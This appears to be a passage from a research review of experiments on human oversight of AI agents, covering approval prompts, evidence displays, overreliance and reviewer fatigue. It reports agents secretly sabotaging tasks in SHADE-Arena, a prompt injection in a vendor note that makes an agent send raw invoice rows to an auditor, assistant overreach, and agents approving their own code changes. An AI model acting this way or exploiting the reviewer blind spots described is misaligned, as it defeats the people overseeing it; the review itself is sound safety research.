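| Arguments for both possible verdicts | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with selected quotes, a version close to an evidence display, improved overall accuracy. Search results without the quotes didn't help, possibly because people still had to find the important passages themselves.

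Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotes helped people more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. The group's overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. A verdict with a confidence figure also caused overreliance, even though the confidence was fairly well calibrated and was 62% or lower for all of these sentences. The verdict alone didn't cause a statistically significant drop in accuracy, although the estimated effect was negative.

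The evidence that quotes are better than every other format is weaker than it might appear from the table. Quotes were significantly better than a verdict with confidence and than arguments for both sides, but not significantly better than the other formats.

The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI added reasoning and a verdict to its quotes, people scored about 15 points higher than with no help if the AI was right, and about 16 points lower if it was wrong. With quotes alone, they scored 8 points higher if the AI was right and 2.5 points higher if it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same on other sentences, adding the reasoning and verdict would work better than quotes alone only if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. In the earlier example of a tool whose flags were right only 8% of the time, a persuasive explanation with each flag could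 therefore make overseers stop many harmless actions.

The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still misled when it was wrong. A likely reason this result differs from the maze experiments is that a faulty path visibly crosses a wall, while a faulty paragraph can look as convincing as a correct one.

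Every kind of help also made people slower, and search results alone slowed them the most. The delay might be acceptable for a single irreversible action but not for a queue of 200 actions.

### What changed with practice

The researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotes, to measure how much quotes could improve the whole system. The majority vote was then correct on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, this raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

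Practice may explain part of the last improvement. The ratings without help came from the first round, while participants from earlier rounds could return to give the ratings with quotes. Individuals without help rated 75.1% of all the sentences correctly at the start and 82.7% by a third round.

In that round, quotes no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing remained useful. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when people had no help, 90.5% with quotes and 88.9% with the full output.

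A company might therefore need to change its reports as overseers gain experience. A list of the places where backups are usually kept might help someone new to a server, but someone who has managed it for years may already know where to look. The results also suggest that practice doesn't necessarily protect people from bad advice. But these participants had only practiced a fact-checking task, and the hotline screeners who resisted wrong scores had much more experience.

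### A harder test with more kinds of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend these results to other subjects. They collected 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, long texts, factual searches, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people answered them without help, and so did GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

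On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of routing questions by confidence reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it was too small to establish whether the improvement was real.

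Perfect routing could have added more, almost 9 points, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the AI's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong, so the software couldn't find those questions. On the deception tasks, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, which recalibrating the scores couldn't fix.

The large gap between people and the AI also made success less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 review of earlier experiments. Jain and colleagues summarize the review as finding that combining people with AI often gives disappointing results, and that people find it harder to add anything when the AI is better at the task.

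Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI had low confidence. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but by only 5.3 points on the others, an increase that wasn't statistically significant.

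Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance, and 61% of participants did adopt the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people without help, so this would not count as overreliance under the Google DeepMind researchers' definition, which requires that help made people do worse. The two suggestions seem to have helped people recognize a correct answer, but not find one when the AI had failed. Participants also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct, so the order in which a tool lists possible explanations might influence an overseer.

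One set of questions, similar to the work of overseeing an agent, used transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents carry out an ordinary task, such as organizing email or managing accounts, while secretly trying to do something harmful. Participants had to judge whether the agent's behavior was suspicious. The majority vote was correct on 42.2% of the transcripts and the AI on 57.8%. Both scored below the 67% that someone would get by always answering "yes" on the full set, in which 71 of the 106 transcripts showed successful sabotage.

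People and the AI made different mistakes on these transcripts. People were better at noticing familiar kinds of fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while the AI was better at catching small deviations in routine work, such as a wrong amount of money. A tool might therefore do better if it used the type of threat, rather than its own confidence, to decide whether a person or the AI reviews an action. However, the researchers found this pattern after the fact and haven't tested such a system.

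In the second kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people, and combined the results. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate searches, but it failed on all 17 deception questions in the test. In one case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The AI produced 14 smaller questions on topics like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and it answered them all itself with high confidence. An evidence display could fail in the same way if it showed the backup's size, location and age but not whether another copy existed.

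## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

In the SHADE-Arena test, participants judged an agent's behavior from a record of the whole task, but an overseer usually has to decide before an action runs, with a short prompt and other work waiting. Several experiments from 2026 put people in roughly that position or had them check an agent's work. None compares a score, a verdict and a cited rule, but together they give some idea of how many bad actions people catch with a plain prompt and how many more they catch with better information.

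### One request, four displays

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

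The researchers tested four displays, each with 20 participants. The first was a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps. The fourth, the "consequence ledger", presented the same facts as the third in a different arrangement.

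The ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top and shows the file's history beside the agent's proposed transfer. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. Participants could open the log entries behind this statement. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the person has to compare the statement with the restriction.

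This puts the ledger between an evidence display and a cited rule. For the backup deletion, it would show the rule "never delete the only copy" and report that a search found no other copy, but leave the employee to conclude that the deletion breaks the rule.

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

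| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The command details, instructions and log together cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points, while rearranging the facts into the ledger cut them by another 8.3. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the rearrangement may have had no effect on approvals. It seemed to save about five seconds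 per decision.

The study was too small to settle the question. People made 120 decisions on harmful requests with each display. Even if every decision came from a different person, a study would need about 450 per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.3 points. Hossain and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned people to the displays at random, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

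The study's biggest limitation for choosing between formats is that the third display added the user's instructions and the log at the same time. The instructions are the closest thing in the study to a policy clause, but their separate effect on people is unknown. The researchers tested the policy and the log separately only in the software that finds the facts for the ledger. When the software no longer compared actions with the user's policy, it detected 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. People may need the policy just as much, although they can sometimes guess what a user would object to.

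The ledger didn't help with every kind of violation. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

All the ledger's statements in the experiment were correct, but a real tool couldn't guarantee that. In the separate test, the full software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. Hossain and colleagues call for a further study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

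### Better judgment or more refusals

A display can reduce harmful approvals simply by making people refuse more often. That happened to some extent here, since approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit other models' work on 19 compliance tasks and varied how detailed a record of the work the auditors received. The auditors caught nearly all the errors regardless of the level of detail. But more elaborate records made some of them reject more correct work, often because they couldn't match the evidence to the option it was meant to support. People might react differently, but a long explanation could also make them more reluctant to approve actions.

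Signal detection theory offers a way to separate judgment from reluctance. It measures how well people distinguish harmful from harmless actions with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

**d′ = z(share of harmful actions stopped) − z(share of harmless actions stopped)**

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who stops harmful and harmless actions equally often has a d′ of 0, however cautious they are. In the ledger study, d′ is about 1.26 for the short description, 1.45 for the command details, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the ledger.

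People with the ledger stopped 76% of harmful requests and refused 14.2% of harmless ones. People with the short description stopped 45% of harmful requests. Based on the values above, they would have stopped about 57% if they had also refused 14.2% of harmless requests but had been no better at telling the two kinds apart. So roughly 12 points of the 31-point improvement came from greater reluctance and 19 from better judgment.

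Whether the improvement is worth the extra refusals depends on how common harm is and how long it takes to repair. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions and 58 more harmless ones, and people would take about 17 seconds longer on each request. If a needless stop wastes five minutes, as in the backup example, the needless stops and longer reviews would add up to about 570 minutes. The ledger would avoid about 1,850 minutes of repairs if each harmful action took 600 minutes to repair, but only about 140 if each took 45.

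That calculation is probably too generous, because people who rarely see a harmful request are likely to become less careful.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic tested people under conditions closer to ordinary use before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

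They refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. From the published totals, it is possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that required approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion mattered most. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked less alarming to people.

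This is strong evidence against relying on plain prompts, but it doesn't show that people would ignore a better report. Anthropic compared people with a classifier and didn't give any group a score, a verdict or a reason. It also didn't publish a false alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked almost everything would also have caught most dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

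In the ledger study, people who saw the short description stopped 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the testers' rate. One likely reason is that half the requests in that study were harmful, so participants had plenty of practice at refusing. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and the testers had coding work to finish.

### Attention over a session

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

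Part of this decline may be due to which testers reached 50 prompts. Someone who approves everything quickly may get through more prompts in a session, and would also be more likely to approve a dangerous command at any point. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command's position was random, so the effect of fatigue or habit could be smaller than the measured decline.

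People who review code written by agents show a similar trend. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rates changed noticeably became more willing to approve, and the effort they put into comments suggests they did so more out of habit than well-founded trust.

Nobody has measured whether a report's format affects this decline. A cited rule changes with the action, so it might hold people's attention longer than a repeated "High risk" label. But it also takes longer to read, and a tired overseer may skip it.

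### Prompts triggered by people's own rules

If people lose concentration when they approve actions one at a time, it might help to let them decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond those requests, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

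The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant. It allowed eight and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

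| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| People's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter check for multiple comparisons.

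The main reason is that people rarely used their rules to decide anything, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140. As a result, 199 of the 245 cases of overreach in this group came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 cases went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why people approved so much more when their own rule had triggered the prompt. The approval rates in the last column aren't directly comparable, because people with a "never" rule didn't see prompts for those actions. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even when the automatically blocked actions count as refusals, about 60% of overreach went ahead in the group that wrote rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, but they weren't asked for their reasons.

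Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote its own rules. The later recruitment doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among the initial participants, the gap between that group and approval of every action was 25.0 points, though only 16 of these participants had written rules.

In all three groups, the prompt gave the same plain description of the action, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", along with any relevant data, recipient or amount. Participants could also click an icon to see the tool's technical name. The prompt didn't include a score, risk level or reason, cite the person's own rule, or point out that the user hadn't requested the action. So although one group wrote rules, the experiment didn't test the effect of citing them.

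The experiment did include something like a very weak verdict. People in the automated review group knew that the assistant would prompt them about actions it was unsure of, so every prompt was a hint that something might be wrong. Seven of their ten prompts were for overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that had to review every action. Yet the automated review group approved overreach slightly more often. A prompt without a reason was apparently not enough of a warning, at least for people who had no chance to learn how often such prompts were justified.

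Some of this overreach was harmless. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some were probably glad of the help. No one risked losing real money or privacy, either. But people in the group with its own rules were asked 56 times to approve a kind of overreach that they themselves had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never commit. They approved it 24 times.

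The participants didn't notice a loss of protection. All three groups gave similar ratings of how much control they had, so a company can't rely on such ratings to find out whether its approval process works.

### Warnings that people miss or find reassuring

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when an attacker has manipulated the agent they are working with. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made a recruitment assistant favor one candidate. The 303 participants each completed three tasks with one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a reminder next to every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

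The share of people who noticed something wrong was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The alert was the closest to a verdict, since it appeared only when there was a reason for suspicion, but three-quarters of the people who received it still noticed nothing wrong. The study measured awareness, not whether people stopped the agent. The group sizes are unclear, because the paper's text gives about 100 people per group and its tables give 183, 60 and 60.

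The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. For a web search, it raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50%. For a travel booking, which took more effort to check, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Each figure for the alert comes from a few dozen people at most, but the pattern agrees with the maze experiments, in which explanations worked when they made errors easy to see.

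People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took these warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of more detailed reports, with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web and records its steps with screenshots. In the second and third studies, participants judged whether the agent's finished answer was correct.

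In the first study, participants worked with the agent on tasks such as comparing an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. The agent did this six times, and only three people noticed, although the full record was available. Several participants found the record too long and repetitive.

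The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the results only hint that people check better against a list of requirements than a list of steps. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

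The third study tested an improved specification against the ordinary record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the evidence was insufficient. People could click on a requirement to see the supporting text and screenshots. This format is similar to a cited rule with a verdict on each clause and a link to the evidence.

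Participants made 48 judgments with each display. They got 72.9% right with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the specification, a difference of two judgments. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. When participants recognized an error, they took about 230 seconds with the specification and 271 with the ordinary record.

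But the specification made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The check marks may have contributed, because the display showed a green one whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the agent was wrong.

The sample was tiny, but the result points to a weakness the ledger study couldn't detect because all its statements were correct. If an oversight tool marks a deletion as compliant with Policy 3 because the agent said it had made another copy, the overseer may approve it faster and more confidently than without the tool. A report about an agent's action should therefore use facts the tool has checked itself. Hossain and colleagues' software does this by recording the agent's commands and their effects and ignoring the agent's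 own account of them.

### The missing trial

A trial that compared a score, a verdict and a cited rule for the same agent actions would need at least five groups, with people assigned to them at random. For the backup deletion, they might see:

| Group | Report shown with the delete command | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Nothing further | Shows what people catch without help |
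| Score | "4% chance of harm" | Tests whether people can apply their own threshold |
| Verdict | "High risk: ask" | Tests a threshold that someone else has set |
| Evidence display | "No other copy found" | Tests the facts alone |
| Cited rule | "Policy 3: never delete the only copy; no other copy found" | Tests what the clause adds to the facts |

The last two groups would avoid the ledger study's problem of adding the policy and the facts together. If both groups did equally well, people would not need the clause to approve single actions. The evidence display is also a serious candidate, because quotes without a verdict helped most in Google DeepMind's first test with fact-checkers.

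All reports on the same action would have to come from the same assessment, or the trial would compare good information in one format with bad information in another. The scores would also have to be calibrated. If each participant decides on 100 flagged actions, 75 with a score of 4% and 25 with a score of 20%, then three of the first group and five of the second should be harmful. The total, 8%, is the same share as in the earlier example of a tool whose flags are mostly false alarms.

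Participants need to know the penalty for each kind of mistake, because the main theoretical advantage of a score is that people facing different penalties can respond to it differently. Some participants could lose the equivalent of 600 minutes from their bonus for each miss and others 45, while everyone would lose five for each false alarm. With the higher penalty, the best policy based on the scores alone is to stop all 100 actions. With the lower penalty, it is to stop only those with a score of 20%, which would lose 235 minutes in total, compared with 360 for allowing everything and 460 for stopping everything. If participants who see scores didn't adjust to their penalties, the extra information in a score would be of little practical use.

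Participants should also be able to investigate, so the simulation could include a searchable list of off-site backups and reduce their bonus for the time they spend searching. Some participants could learn at the start that the company keeps copies on tape that the tool doesn't search. This would test which format best helps people combine the tool's report with what they already know.

Some of the reports would need to be wrong. The tool might report "no other copy found" when one exists, or cite a rule that the file is exempt from. The score and verdict for the same action should reflect the same error. If every report were correct, people who followed them all would look like good overseers, and the trial would favor whichever format is most persuasive.

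The harmful actions should appear at random positions, with some near the beginning and some after at least 50 prompts. The researchers could then measure how each format affects the decline in attention without confusing that decline with differences between people. They should also vary how common harmful actions are, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, because a format that works when half the requests are harmful may fail when one in a hundred is.

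The trial needs many more participants if harmful actions are rare. To detect a difference like the one between the log and the ledger, each format would need roughly 450 decisions on harmful actions. If each participant saw eight harmful actions, that would take about 56 people per format, or 280 in total. If each saw only one in 100 prompts, it would take 2,250 in total. Both totals are somewhat too low because comparing several formats raises the risk of a chance result, and the first is also too low because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Even the larger trial would need only about twice as many people as Anthropic's experiment.

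The main result should be a weighted sum of misses, false alarms and time spent. Experiments should also report separately what share of harmful actions and what share of harmless actions people stopped, because a single accuracy figure would not show whether a format had improved people's judgment or just made them refuse more actions.

A company could run a smaller version of such an experiment with its own overseers, who know its systems and have real work to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers by planting proposals that contain a significant error, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. It also suggests tracking approval times, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. A company that already runs these tests could randomly vary the format of its reports and compare how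 many planted errors people catch with each format.

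## Usage logs and surveys of people overseeing agents

The people in these experiments knew they were in a study, and most had little to lose. Usage logs and surveys cover people who oversee agents in their own work. They show how often people approve what agents propose, and what people say they want to know before deciding. They can't isolate the effect of a report's format, because nobody assigned people to different formats.

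### Approved commands and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. A plan is a proposal for a whole task, which the agent writes before it changes anything. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

Careful overseers could have a 97% approval rate. If 1 in 1,000 prompts concerned a harmful action, an overseer who stopped every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the rejected commands were harmful, so users may have caught most of the dangerous commands or almost none. Its experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

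The 97% also excludes actions that users had told Claude Code not to ask about. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

An approval in a log doesn't always mean that a person made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a startup where coding agents used people's accounts. An agent submitted the required approval for 71 changes to the main version of the code, and the platform recorded these approvals the same way it would have recorded a person's.

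People might examine a plan more closely than a command because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. A command may make sense only to someone who remembers the previous ten steps. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started. In the backup example, an employee who reads "delete the largest files that nobody has opened for a year" can object to the whole approach. By the time the delete command appears, the employee may be busy with something else.

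But the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't show that the format makes people pay more attention. Plans are much rarer than prompts, so people have less chance to tire of them. People also tend to ask for plans when they already expect to check the work. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. They used plans mostly for larger features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, and often sent small changes straight to the agent.

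People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In an experiment by Felder and colleagues, developers who reviewed plans in Claude Code or Codex mostly asked for clarification, a clearer presentation, different software behavior or another way of building the feature. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. A 39% rejection rate for plans may therefore reflect how often people are dissatisfied with an agent's work in general.

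Approving plans can also become a formality. Six of the ten practitioners said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, which requires engineers to approve a plan before an agent writes code. Engineers approved 82% of its plans.

The way a tool displays a plan appears to affect what people look for. Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, that lists the assumptions behind a plan, gives the evidence for each or marks it as unsupported, and lets the reader comment on it directly. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan in Waypoint and another in their agent's usual plan mode. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the usual mode, and 15 requests about what the software should do, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising took 18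 minutes with Waypoint and 8 minutes without it.

The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, although they did not score significantly better on a quiz about it. Since the code from all 32 plans passed the researchers' tests of the required behavior, the study can't show whether Waypoint helps people stop a bad plan. To find out whether plans themselves make people more careful, researchers would have to show some people a harmful step in a plan and show others the same step as a command.

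### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading files that contain secrets. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

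Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues point out that the two tasks differ, since a reviewer can return to code after the agent has written it, while someone approving an action has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work.

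Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That would favor reports that give facts over reports that give only a label, but the researchers tested 76 such relationships and found only six that were significant. In one of those six, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of secrets without close review.

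Developers who knew about the risks didn't seem to review agents' actions more closely. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't fully explained by heavy users both hearing about more incidents and getting more careless. Perhaps people who approve quickly run into more incidents, or people who know the risks are more willing to admit to bad habits. The result gives companies little reason to expect that general warnings about agents will make people read prompts more carefully.

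These are self-reports, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. The researchers also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings.

The most common reason these developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Overseers may therefore look first for signs that the agent has misunderstood the request, and scores, verdicts and cited rules don't necessarily show those signs.

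### What approvers say they need

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Four considerations came up repeatedly:

- **Scope.** 81.3% were more likely to allow an action if its access was clearly limited, for example to one folder.
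- **Fit with the task.** 67.3% were less likely to allow a request that didn't match what they had asked for.
- **Consequences.** 76.6% paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.
- **Reversibility.** Interviewees cared whether they could undo a mistake. One relied on backups and version control for this, and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally.

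The three reports on the backup deletion would answer these questions unevenly:

| What the approver wants to know | "4% chance of harm" | "High risk: ask" | "Policy 3: never delete the only copy; no other copy found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the action affect? | No answer | No answer | A file with no known copy |
| Is it what I asked for? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What could go wrong? | How likely harm is, but not what kind | A hint that it could be serious | Permanent loss of the file, but not how likely it is to matter |
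| Can I undo it? | No answer | No answer | Probably not |

The cited rule does best, but partly because this rule happens to be about reversibility. An approver shown "Policy 9: no changes outside the project folder" would learn about scope but have to guess the rest. An evidence display could cover all four questions with text such as "Company backup, outside the project folder; you asked to 'free up storage'; no other copy found; can't be undone". Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how.

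But a tool can show more facts than people will review. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh argue for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning the few details that let a person recognize a failure in time to act. They also note that a confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a clear record of the agent's actions.

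The needs that Salerno and colleagues report don't include a probability of harm. One interviewee asked for clearer risk levels, which would be closer to a verdict. A probability might still be useful, since people rarely see one in current tools and may not think to ask for it. An approver who knows that a deletion is irreversible still needs some idea of how likely anyone is to miss the file. People can also be wrong about what helps them. Bansal and colleagues found that participants liked explanations that didn't make them more accurate.

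### When the overseer gets tired

A better report can't help much if the overseer has stopped reading. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. If overseers' attention is limited, a tool has to be selective about what it sends them.

Turan explored this with a simulation, using the 125 coding actions on which simulated reviewers had disagreed. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulated tool allowed actions below a threshold and sent the rest to a reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depended on the number of reviews so far, *n*, and on a capacity, *C*:

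**chance of catching it = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*) once *n* exceeds *C*, but never below 0.2**

The reviewer catches everything until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the chance of a catch falls to 50% by the 50th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the threshold is high, the tool allows some of them itself. If it is low, the reviewer gets tired and approves them. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the best policy always sent fewer than all the actions to the reviewer:

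| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the tool sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's recommendation depends on the assumption that people tire. When Turan left out fatigue and weighed only misses against false alarms, the best policy was to send almost everything for human review.

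However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, so a company can't use the simulation to work out how many prompts are too many. The curve also overestimates how many dangerous actions reviewers catch early in a session, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even then. And Turan judged that about two-thirds of the 125 actions needed a person's approval or should be blocked by the tool, a far higher share than an overseer would normally see.

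Sending reviewers fewer actions helps only if the score ranks the actions well. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are harmful and come up in random order. With Turan's curve and a capacity of 25, a reviewer who saw all 100 would catch between five and six of the harmful ones on average. If the tool sent only the 25 with the highest scores, and these included eight harmful ones, the reviewer would catch all eight. But if the scores were no better than chance, those 25 would include only two or three harmful actions, and the company would do better to send everything.

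So a score can help decide which actions to send to a person, even if the person never sees the number. The tool can block some of the other actions itself and let the agent look for a safer route, as Claude Code does.

Fatigue also affects how high the threshold for interrupting someone should be. The earlier formula treated a false alarm as five wasted minutes. If each interruption also makes the overseer a little less likely to catch the next harmful action, a false alarm does more harm than that, and the harm keeps growing once the overseer is tired. A tool that gives scores can raise its threshold as the number of prompts grows, but a tool that only matches rules has no threshold to raise, so the company would have to decide which rules no longer justify an interruption.

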